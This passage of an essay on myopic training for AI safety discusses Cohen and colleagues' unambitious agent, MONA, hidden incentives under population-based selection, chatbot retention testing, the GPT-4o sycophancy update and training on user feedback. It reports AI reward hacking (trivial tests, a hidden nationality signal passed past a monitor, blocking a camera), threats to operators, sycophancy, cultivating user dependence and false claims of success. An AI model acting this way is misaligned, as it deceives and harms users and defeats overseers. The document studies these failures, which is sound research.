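The myopic agent maximizes its expected reward for the rest of the episode. A plan to gain power outside the room can't raise that reward, because all the episode's rewards are final before the plan has any effect. Cohen and colleagues call an agent with no use for outside power "unambitious".

The agent may still have an incentive to gain power inside the room. Because it earns no reward after the door opens, it has a reason to keep the operator there until the last step. A chat assistant rewarded for every message would have a similar reason to keep its user talking, however myopic its training.

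### What the proof needs

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the agent's actions, and this is more likely when the agent expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues first prove that the probability of these episodes shrinks towards zero and that, in the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the world-models the agent considers, and that the mentor's true policy is among the policies it considers. To satisfy these assumptions, the agent must consider so many possibilities that no real computer could run it.

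The safety result requires both that the rewards are final and that the agent believes they are. Suppose the agent has learned a world-model in which its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell in the computer ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, this model fits the evidence as well as one in which the reward is whatever the operator entered. But an agent that plans with it might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that changes the cell. The requirement that rewards are final can also fail. If a chat service lets users revise their ratings the next day, for example, the rating isn't final when the conversation ends.

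Cohen and colleagues deal with this by favoring world-models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, two extra cells make a model 100 times less probable before any evidence, other things being equal. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

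They have to assume that this is so. A *benign* world-model, in their sense, is one whose rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode caused. The assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate one. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. The theorem is then

lim (β → 0) P[from some episode onwards, every world-model the agent plans with is benign] = 1

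The theorem doesn't bound how many episodes this takes. For the episodes before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons for optimism, mainly that the agent would soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Their evidence for the memory assumption is also indirect. Among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

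### When the operator leaves persuaded

The theorem concerns the agent's incentives, so it doesn't rule out lasting effects on the operator that the agent had no incentive to cause. Suppose the operator asks for investment advice. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give a convincing answer, and that training selects for a correct one only to the extent that the operator can recognize it. If the answer convinces her, she enters a high reward and leaves the room believing it. She may then invest her savings accordingly and accept the next answer more readily.

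This is consistent with the proof, because the agent persuaded her to get a reward inside the episode, and her later trust is a by-product. But an impact penalty that stopped when the door opened would miss that trust. The weekly user is in a weaker position than the operator, because she can move her money while the chat is still open.

Cohen and colleagues don't consider deception of this kind dangerous, because people can find the fault and try again. They imagine operators who discover that a convincing solution was wrong, return better informed, and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. This works if each episode makes the operators better at judging the next one. If the episodes instead make them more trusting, as with the weekly user, they may never look for the fault.

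They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no incentive to withdraw the threat, since it doesn't care what happens outside. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, so he can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This is convincing if the operator knows he is being threatened, but less helpful if he becomes the agent's instrument without noticing, a possibility they mention.

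### MONA

A sealed room is impractical for an assistant with millions of users, and an agent that considers only the present episode may be bad at tasks that require planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method that addresses the second problem, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The agent learns from one step at a time, and an overseer supplies the foresight by judging in advance how useful each step will be.

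An ordinary reinforcement learning agent in state sᵢ learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ · r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed over all later steps j

A MONA agent learns to maximize

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't appear in the formula. If an action sets up a trick ten steps later, the agent gains from the setup only if the overseer thinks the action is a good idea.

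Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none sufficient alone. Building a user's trust in one conversation and exploiting it in another would be an example if the ratings from both counted towards the assistant's reward.

Their Theorem 3.1 states the result in terms of *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on some part of the world if it could do better by controlling it. To find these incentives, one draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. There is a control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through X, to a reward that the agent is trying to maximize. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the diagram contains the path

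aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

so the agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from the present one to the last. (In this diagram, sᵢ is the state that the action affects directly.) For MONA, the only such paths are

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ

The agent has a control incentive on the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. As the second path shows, it still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making the overseer believe that a bad action will turn out well.

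### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short programming problems. Each episode had two steps. In the first, the model read a problem and wrote ten test cases, each an input with its expected output. In the second, it wrote a program to solve the problem. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

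The model could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but far too easy. Because it already programmed well, the researchers prompted it to behave like a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They used 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in where episodes ended. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the test-writing step with the reward that the program earned later. For MONA, the researchers split each two-step episode into two one-step episodes before updating the model. The grade for the tests served as the approval, since good tests contribute only indirectly to a correct program.

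After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote better programs. By about 500 steps, the ordinary version was cheating openly. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to its reward. Later, it wrote programs that returned a constant whatever the input.

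The MONA version sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary version, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither version had seen. Both versions tried the cheating strategy during training, so the MONA version hadn't just failed to discover it.

In the other two settings, ordinary training taught Gemini to pass along a loan applicant's nationality without a monitor noticing, and taught a gridworld agent to block a camera so that it could score twice. MONA taught neither behavior. One variant of the gridworld started with an agent that always blocked the camera. In the best of three trials, MONA trained it to stop about as quickly as it taught a new agent to do the task properly. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to retrain an assistant that already cultivates its users. However, the gridworld approval came from a policy that did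 the task perfectly, and nobody has such a policy for advising a person.

### When approval depends on what happens next

The loan experiment also showed how to break MONA. In the first step, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality. In the second, it accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the summary. The experiment used data generated so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time.

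In one version, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment of the summary with a measured result. They gave the summary to a frozen model, which was no longer being trained, let it decide on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent still learned from only one step at a time, but the hacking returned. The agent learned to describe applicants of one nationality more favorably than those of the other, and the frozen model decided accordingly.

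The diagram explains why. Once the approval depends on what happens in the next step, it contains the path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → rᵢᴬ

and the agent has a control incentive on the next state after all. The algorithm still looks one step ahead, but the reward it receives now contains information about the following step. So a developer can't establish the first premise by pointing to the algorithm alone. It also depends on how people or programs compute the reward.

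Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to compute approval. The safest ask the overseer to predict whether an action will help, without seeing what happens. Riskier versions hand the prediction to someone more capable or simulate the rest of the task. At the far end, the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards the action for it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Even a prediction market can cause trouble, because traders could notice that a loan summary contains a hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without ever telling the overseer why. Similarly, if a chat company ran a market on which replies lead users to renew their subscriptions, traders could favor replies that make people dependent.

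Later work has begun to test imperfect approval, though only in the camera gridworld. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the original result using the data files that Farquhar and colleagues released. In those files, the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The check confirms that the published data support the claim, but it didn't fully rerun the training.

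Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, another estimated the probability that it was hacking, and the approval was the difference between them. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. So the result can't show whether a learned overseer would stay safe if the agent became competent.

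### From a step to a conversation

To apply MONA to the weekly assistant, a developer has to decide what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues mention a single turn of dialogue as a natural choice. The reward for each reply would then be its immediate rating plus an overseer's approval, with nothing from later replies, whether in the same chat or a month afterwards. If a whole conversation were one step, the assistant could learn to manipulate the user over twenty messages, and this would count as a single-step hack under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues advise making the step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

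Applying MONA across conversations is an extrapolation, because every experiment on it involved steps within one episode. None included a memory store, a person who went away for a week, or a user whose trust grew. The theorem's logic carries over if you replace the next state in the diagram with the user's condition next week, but nobody has tested whether the training result also carries over.

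The example of the reply that costs a point today shows how much would depend on the overseer. The approval figures here are invented, like the ratings:

| How the reply earns its reward | Today's rating | Added to it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training over ten conversations | −1 | +4.5 from later ratings | +3.5 |
| Overseer sees no value in her greater trust | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Overseer expects her to benefit from greater trust | −1 | +2 | +1 |
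| Approval computed from her actual later ratings | −1 | +4.5 | +3.5 |

Only the second row discourages the reply. In the last row, the developer includes later conversations in the reward, which makes the first premise false. In the third row, the first premise is still true because the update depends only on a forecast, as with the rater who predicted profits. But approval now rewards cultivation immediately, which makes the second premise false. Carlsmith also thinks that using short episodes to produce long-term optimization makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, and MONA's far-sighted approval could be training of that kind.

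For the first premise to hold for a chat assistant, the developer would have to fix each rating when the conversation ends and credit it only to replies in that conversation. The people who give approval would also have to judge replies without knowing whether the user came back. A developer can control all of this, so the premise is achievable. But it isn't safe to assume that it holds for any particular product, since a record of who came back is easy to collect and useful for raising revenue.

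### What Farquhar and colleagues do not claim

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent hacks that take only one step, and give sycophancy as an example. An assistant that agrees with its user can earn a good rating immediately. If the user also comes to trust it more, the assistant has cultivated that trust without giving up any reward. Their test-writing setting also allowed a one-step hack, because in the second step the model could write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer.

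They also say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee that a behavior won't occur. A model might have acquired a disposition before this training, or might stumble on a long-term hack whose first step happens to be rewarded immediately. An existing disposition can be strong. In the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model got more reward for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention it openly, and they suspect it was already disinclined to do so before the training began.

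MONA may also make an agent less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rejected it. But Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA with a perfect overseer finds the best policy, and that with an expert's value estimates it does at least as well as imitating the expert. Even so, they recommended in 2025 that developers not yet train their systems with MONA, because monitoring and correcting current systems was probably enough. A developer of a chat assistant who followed this advice would rely on monitors to notice cultivation, which is hard to detect from single conversations.

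### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2020 post, *Arguments against myopic training*, that this kind of method achieves less than it seems to. His main point is that a supervisor who wants a competent agent must work out which actions lead to which results. Suppose she approves of an action to the extent that she expects it to bring in more berries. If she predicts well, her approval has the same faults as a reward for berries, because the agent learns to do whatever brings them in, including gaining resources and power.

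This problem might arise if a rater based approval on how much a reply would improve the weekly user's finances over the next year. If the assistant's advice is good, the user will do better by following it, so replies that make her more compliant would earn approval even if the rater has no wish to make her dependent.

Ngo also thinks that myopic training gives up a great deal. Suppose an agent sends an email whose value isn't yet clear. In ordinary training, the supervisor can wait for the response before giving any reward, and the algorithm will pass the credit back to the email. In myopic training, she has to judge the email when the agent sends it. She could instead wait to see how everything turned out before approving each action, which Ngo calls semi-myopia. But if the agent's first nine actions had manipulated her into loving the result of the tenth, she would approve of all nine.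 The loan experiment later produced a version of this problem, with a frozen model in place of the manipulated supervisor.

Defenders of myopic training replied that a small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophe worth causing, while a small mistake in approval is unlikely to, because a supervisor who saw the agent trying to seize power to get berries would disapprove. Ngo answered that a careful supervisor could also notice this during ordinary training. Defenders also argued that people often judge actions by habits and rules, without forecasting anything, and that the supervisor may be more capable than the agent, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Some preferred to train the agent to imitate what the supervisor would do, so that nobody scores its actions by their effects. Both sides agreed that myopic training need not produce a model that thinks myopically, which matters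 for whether a deployed model behaves as trained.

The reply about rules partly works for cultivation. A rater doesn't need a forecast to reject a reply that tells the user not to ask her accountant, or one that pleads with her to stay. Forecasting matters more for the good tip, which breaks no rule and adds to her dependence in a way that shows only after many weeks. Someone would have to check on her then to learn that such replies do harm. If the developer uses that finding to decide which individual replies to approve, the reward again depends on later conversations. The developer could instead use it only to revise the raters' instructions, but the next round of training would still respond, more slowly, to what happened after earlier conversations ended.

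## Hidden incentives and what brings them back

Even if no update to the weekly assistant depends on anything after the conversation ends, a developer who has trained several versions may keep the one whose users come back most. Training as a whole could then favor cultivation even though no individual update does, and the third step in the case for myopic training would fail. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in small experiments that this kind of selection can undo myopia (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*). They also found an ordinary algorithm that sometimes failed to be myopic without such selection.

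### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

In their terms, an incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's measured performance. Given enough capacity and training, a learner to which the incentive is *revealed* would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and a learner from which it is *hidden* would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

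If a news service scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks, and some readers are harder to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive those readers away because doing so could raise its score. An algorithm that never connects its recommendations with who visits later won't learn this, so the incentive stays hidden. But if the developer trains twenty recommenders and keeps the most accurate, the winner may be one that happened to drive the difficult readers away, in which case the selection has revealed the incentive. Even then, perhaps no recommender will pursue it, because learning which articles make those readers leave may be too hard.

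A hidden incentive is different from an absent one. A model could always get a better test score by memorizing the test questions. Researchers hide this incentive by keeping the questions out of the training data, but it remains and can take effect if someone includes them by mistake. Similarly, a user who trusts the assistant more will rate later conversations more generously, whether or not the algorithm credits earlier replies for those ratings. The incentive to cultivate her trust would be absent only if that trust could not improve any later result, for example because the assistant never talked to the same person twice.

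Krueger and colleagues think that hiding an incentive can be useful, and that developers often do it without realizing. They worry that a developer who doesn't know what is hiding the incentive may reveal it by making a seemingly harmless change to the learning algorithm, without changing the reward.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Their main test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent's only opponent is its own previous move, which it can't observe. The rewards are:

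| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting now earns 1/2 more than cooperating but lowers the next reward by 1. If the agent cooperated just before a run of ten rounds, always cooperating earns it a total of 0 over that run, while always defecting earns it 1/2 in the first round and −1/2 in each of the other nine, for a total of −4.

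Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the algorithm is supposed to optimize only the present reward. A myopic learner should always defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test. The names can mislead because cooperation sounds desirable. The weekly assistant would be "cooperating" if it gave a reply that loses a point today but makes the user's later ratings more generous.

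The test works because the same behavior looks bad over one step and good over many. Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates, and let c be 1 if its previous move was to cooperate and 0 if it was to defect. The expected reward now is

c − p/2 − 1/2

If c is fixed, raising p lowers the reward. But an agent that has used the same p all along will have cooperated last time with probability p, so its average reward is

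p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

which rises with p. A learner that follows the first formula ends up defecting, and one that follows the second ends up cooperating.

### Which learners passed

REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient method, learned to defect almost every time, so it passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents at once. At set intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. REINFORCE still trained each agent between selections, with the same rewards and a discount of 0, yet the agents often learned to cooperate.

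This happened more in large populations and with short intervals. The populations had 10, 100 or 1,000 agents, and a larger one is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent that does well. A shorter interval gives selection more chances to copy that agent.

A second test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner had to guess two random numbers that each averaged 0. If it guessed more than 0.5 for one, the other would be exactly 0 in the next round, and so easy to predict. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduced the error in the next. Ordinary training again passed, while population-based training with large populations often failed.

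### Two ways to learn from the future

One cause is that the selection can cover a longer period than the updates do. To isolate this cause, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE process, which adjusted the agent to maximize its total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. A total over two steps can include both the 1/2 that the agent gives up by cooperating and the 1 it gains a step later.

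Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to collect a better reward.

The example starts with five agents that all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting and scores 1/2, so selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. On the next step, the original defector scores −1/2 and the new copy scores 1/2. One step later, both score −1/2 while the remaining cooperators still score 0, so selection starts replacing defectors with cooperators. Selection uses only one reward at a time, but each reward partly depends on the previous move.

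Q-learning can make a similar mistake with no outer loop at all. With a discount of 0, it keeps an estimate of the average reward for each move and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. In the experiment, it acted at random 10% of the time. If both previous moves were equally common, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would correctly defect. Suppose instead that the agent repeats its previous move nine times out of ten. The averages become

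cooperate: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1

defect: 0.9 × (−1/2) + 0.1 × 1/2 = −0.4

Cooperating now looks better, although defecting would still earn 1/2 more at any step. REINFORCE avoids this error because, for any fixed p, its next move doesn't depend on its last one.

In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues highlight, Q-learning kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. But the appendix to *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* reports a larger set of 30 runs, in which only 10 agents learned to cooperate. Even those needed help from the experimenters, who fixed the first "previous move" as cooperation and gave the agent one artificial memory of being punished for defecting. Without such a start, every agent learned to defect. So a discount of 0 doesn't guarantee that Q-learning will be myopic, but the experiment gives no reason to think that it usually won't be.

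### A simulated news service

To get closer to a real product, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a reader would click, and the service showed its top choice. Each choice then changed the audience in two ways. Readers became more interested in whatever topic they saw, and their loyalty, which determined how often their type visited, grew with their interest in the article at the top. If g is the loyalty of the current reader's type and w its interest in that article, the rule was

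new g = g + 0.03 × w

The experiment compared ordinary training with population-based training, which selected the most accurate of 20 learners every ten steps. Over 20 trials with matched random seeds, selection made predictions improve faster. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of readers shift faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of one type of reader.

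The simulation's rules make readers change under any recommender, so the effect of selection has to be measured by comparing learners under population-based training with ordinary learners of the same accuracy. The learners under population-based training changed their readers more only when their accuracy was above about 60%, and below that they changed them less. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If that holds more generally, a test on a weak chatbot could miss a problem that appears in a better one.

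This evidence is early and comes from very small systems. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma has one adjustable number, and the recommender has a single hidden layer of 100 units. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has written code that replicates parts of the prisoner's dilemma test, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with a language model and returning users. The tests still show that a myopic update rule is not the same as a myopic training process, because one counterexample is enough.

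### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. The cooperative learner therefore gains no advantage over its rivals, and selection does not favor it.

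In both small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. In every run, swapping also stopped Q-learning from cooperating.

Swapping didn't work in the news simulation. It made no significant difference to how fast or how far readers changed when selection was used, and mostly hindered learning when it wasn't. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the twenty audiences become different over time and the best recommendations for one are no longer the best for another. Chat users differ from the start, so swapping assistants between them could easily have the same problem.

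### Choosing chatbots by who comes back

Companies often compare versions of a product in an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to versions and measures what they do. If each user keeps the same version for weeks, the test can reveal an incentive to cultivate users even when the company looks only at ratings of single conversations.

The prisoner's dilemma table shows why, if its rewards are treated as ratings. A company might compare one assistant that always "cooperates", which builds trust but slightly lowers today's rating, with another that always "defects". If each user stays with one assistant, the first averages 0 and the second −1/2, so the company picks the first. If the company instead assigns an assistant at random for every conversation, trust built by one also benefits the other. The first then averages −1/2 and the second 0, so the company picks the second. This random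 assignment is a form of context swapping, but with it the company couldn't tell which assistant brings users back.

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, ran tests of the first kind at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends and fictional characters. Their chatbot produced four replies to each message, and a second model, trained on signals such as whether the user kept writing or pressed a button for a different reply, chose among them. The researchers gave separate groups of new users one of three versions of this second model, or a baseline without it, for 30 days. Retention is the share of these users active on day 30.

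| What the choosing model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A developer would choose the first version to get long conversations and the third to get returning users. None of the three choosing models learned from what happened after a conversation ended, so choosing a version by its retention adds a month-long outer loop to a system trained on much shorter signals. Irvine and colleagues describe retention as the measure companies will often aim to optimize.

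Higher retention doesn't prove that users became dependent, since they may have come back because the replies were better. The version that avoided unwanted replies did almost as well as the best one, which fits that explanation. The results come from the company's own preprint, in which a few other figures are still placeholders.

*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern with Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot: the people with the longest conversations had fewer of them, and the people who came back most often had shorter ones. The data are correlational, so they don't show whether shorter chats would bring people back.

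Some developers compare how quickly users drift away. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) models a chatbot's engagement t days after the start as

E(t) = α · t^γ

and compares the values of α and γ for different systems. If two chatbots have the same α but one has a γ that is higher by 0.1, it will have about 1.4 times the engagement of the other by day 30. A developer who selects for a high γ is selecting directly for what happens in later conversations, whatever the reason users stay.

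### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of such a choice at a large company is an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Its engineers train models with reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals, test many small adjustments separately, and combine them into a candidate. They then run evaluations, ask experts to try the candidate, and give it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage patterns.

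This update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it had responded well.

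*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives an inside account of how OpenAI chose a new version of ChatGPT. Engineers made many candidates and narrowed them to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B testing, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure of success.

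So an outer loop at OpenAI did select on results across conversations, and the selected version turned out to be sycophantic. It's less clear how much the return visits mattered, because users also preferred HH's individual replies, and a company that ignored return visits might have chosen HH too. Both accounts trace the flattery to training that gave too much weight to what users liked, so the selection process probably didn't create that behavior, though it did release it to the public.

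In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That seems right, but a longer-term measure would have helped only if it measured the right thing. Whether users return daily is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and it also favored HH. A measure of whether people were better off after a month might have counted against HH.

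Return visits remained important to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, under pressure from competitors, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A spokesperson told them that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but users also return more when they become dependent on it.

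However, OpenAI doesn't keep everything its most loyal users want. It decided to retire GPT-4o despite the protests, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate, still used the model every day.

### Is selection too weak to matter?

Carlsmith accepts that outer loops can create incentives across episodes. In his example, a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game, which would favor an agent that sacrificed earlier games to win that one. But Carlsmith adds that, depending on the details, such loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, which updates the agents during training.

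Choosing among finished models can shape behavior far less than gradient descent does. Choosing one of five finalists conveys at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of information. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so if each had involved such a choice, the total would be at most about 12 bits, too few to specify a plan for winning a particular user's trust. Gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers thousands of times.

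But selection doesn't have to produce the plan, because each finalist already has a complete way of talking to people. If warmth varies among five finalists along a bell curve, the warmest will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. If nobody asks for warmth but the developer selects for something that has a correlation of only 0.5 with it, the winner will still on average be 0.58 standard deviations above the mean. After five rounds, with each new set of finalists varying as much around the last winner, the model would be about 2.9 standard deviations warmer than at the start.

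That calculation assumes that gradient descent doesn't counteract selection. If building trust lowers today's rating by a point, each round of training will tend to remove the habit again, and a few choices a year probably couldn't restore it fast enough. The prisoner's dilemma supports Carlsmith here, since selection overcame the immediate loss from cooperating only when it was frequent and had many agents to choose from. But if the habit has no downside within the conversation, even weak selection can spread it. And if users reward the habit with a thumbs-up, as they did with flattery, gradient descent and selection both reinforce it. Carlsmith's reply is therefore fairly convincing for cultivation that requires an immediate sacrifice, but much less convincing for cultivation that doesn't.

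Researchers' own decisions can also turn weak selection into strong pressure. OpenAI says it is always experimenting with new reward signals, and the weight it gives each one shapes the model. Suppose an engineer notices that models trained with more weight on user feedback keep more users, so she raises that weight. Her decision contains only a few bits of information, but gradient descent applies the new weight in every later update. She may not know that she has brought back an incentive the algorithm was hiding.

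Live training would let this happen without an engineer. Carlsmith generally assumes that developers will keep sampling a deployed model's conversations, assigning them rewards and updating the model, which he calls online training. Irvine and colleagues planned a similar cycle, in which the latest user conversations would train the chatbot and its reward model in turn. Many ratings would then come from people who had used much the same assistant for months. A reward model without access to this history might credit the style of the current reply with goodwill that earlier replies in the same style had built up. This would repeat Q-learning's mistake, and the developer might still call the training myopic because each rating applied to a single reply.

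An impact penalty inside training doesn't restrain any of these loops. Suppose five versions of the weekly assistant all stay within the limit on how much a user's trust may change during a conversation, and the developer releases the one with the best retention. The five can't differ much in the influence the penalty measures, but they can differ freely in how much trust grows between conversations. The developer is therefore choosing mainly between different amounts of influence that the penalty doesn't measure.

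## Cultivation that no incentive asked for

Suppose a developer closes all of these loops, so that each rating counts only for the conversation it came from and nobody selects a model by whether its users return. Training then doesn't reward the weekly assistant for the trust its user brings to her next conversation, but the assistant might build that trust anyway. The replies that earn good ratings today may also make her dependent. Cultivation would then not reduce the assistant's reward in the current conversation, and the second step in the case for myopic training would fail. Or the assistant may have learned a goal that extends beyond the conversation. The fourth step would then fail, because the deployed model would pursue something its training never rewarded.

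### Users who change before they rate

An assistant that fills in a user's budget for her earns a good rating because she gets a finished budget. She also practices budgeting less, so she may need the assistant more next month.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when training favors changing the person who gives the reward. It adds to the standard model a variable θ that represents the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function, so she may reward the same action differently after θ changes.

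In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man who dislikes them at first. The first one earns −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one earns +100. An agent that looks only one step ahead won't show him the first. Three steps earn −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so an agent with a horizon of three or more steps will convert him. Here a short horizon prevents the conversion, as supporters of myopic training hope.

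Shortening an agent's horizon doesn't always remove its incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues describe three effects. First, the agent can practice fewer kinds of influence, because influence that takes N steps needs a horizon of at least N. Second, influence that is rewarded late becomes less worthwhile. Third, the reward leaves out the long-term harms of influence, which can make some influence more attractive. For example, a clickbait headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so it is the best choice at a horizon of one step and a bad choice at longer horizons. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

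The timing of the rating matters too. If the person judges every step at the end, in her final state of mind θ_H, the agent maximizes

Σₜ R(θ_H; sₜ, aₜ)

By then Bob is a conspiracy theorist and gives +100 even to the first item, so converting him is optimal at a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chat assistants on human judgments resembles this objective, because people compare replies after reading them. The weekly user also rates a conversation after it has affected her, so if it persuaded her to rely on the assistant, her rating already reflects that reliance.

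### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns from short conversations with users who reward bad conduct. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Another model generated about 128,000 opening situations. Some users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to drink, gamble or steal. Others wanted tickets from an assistant whose booking tool had failed, asked whether to try something risky, or raised a political question.

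Each conversation lasted one or two turns. A language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on both groups, and repeated the cycle with the updated assistant.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

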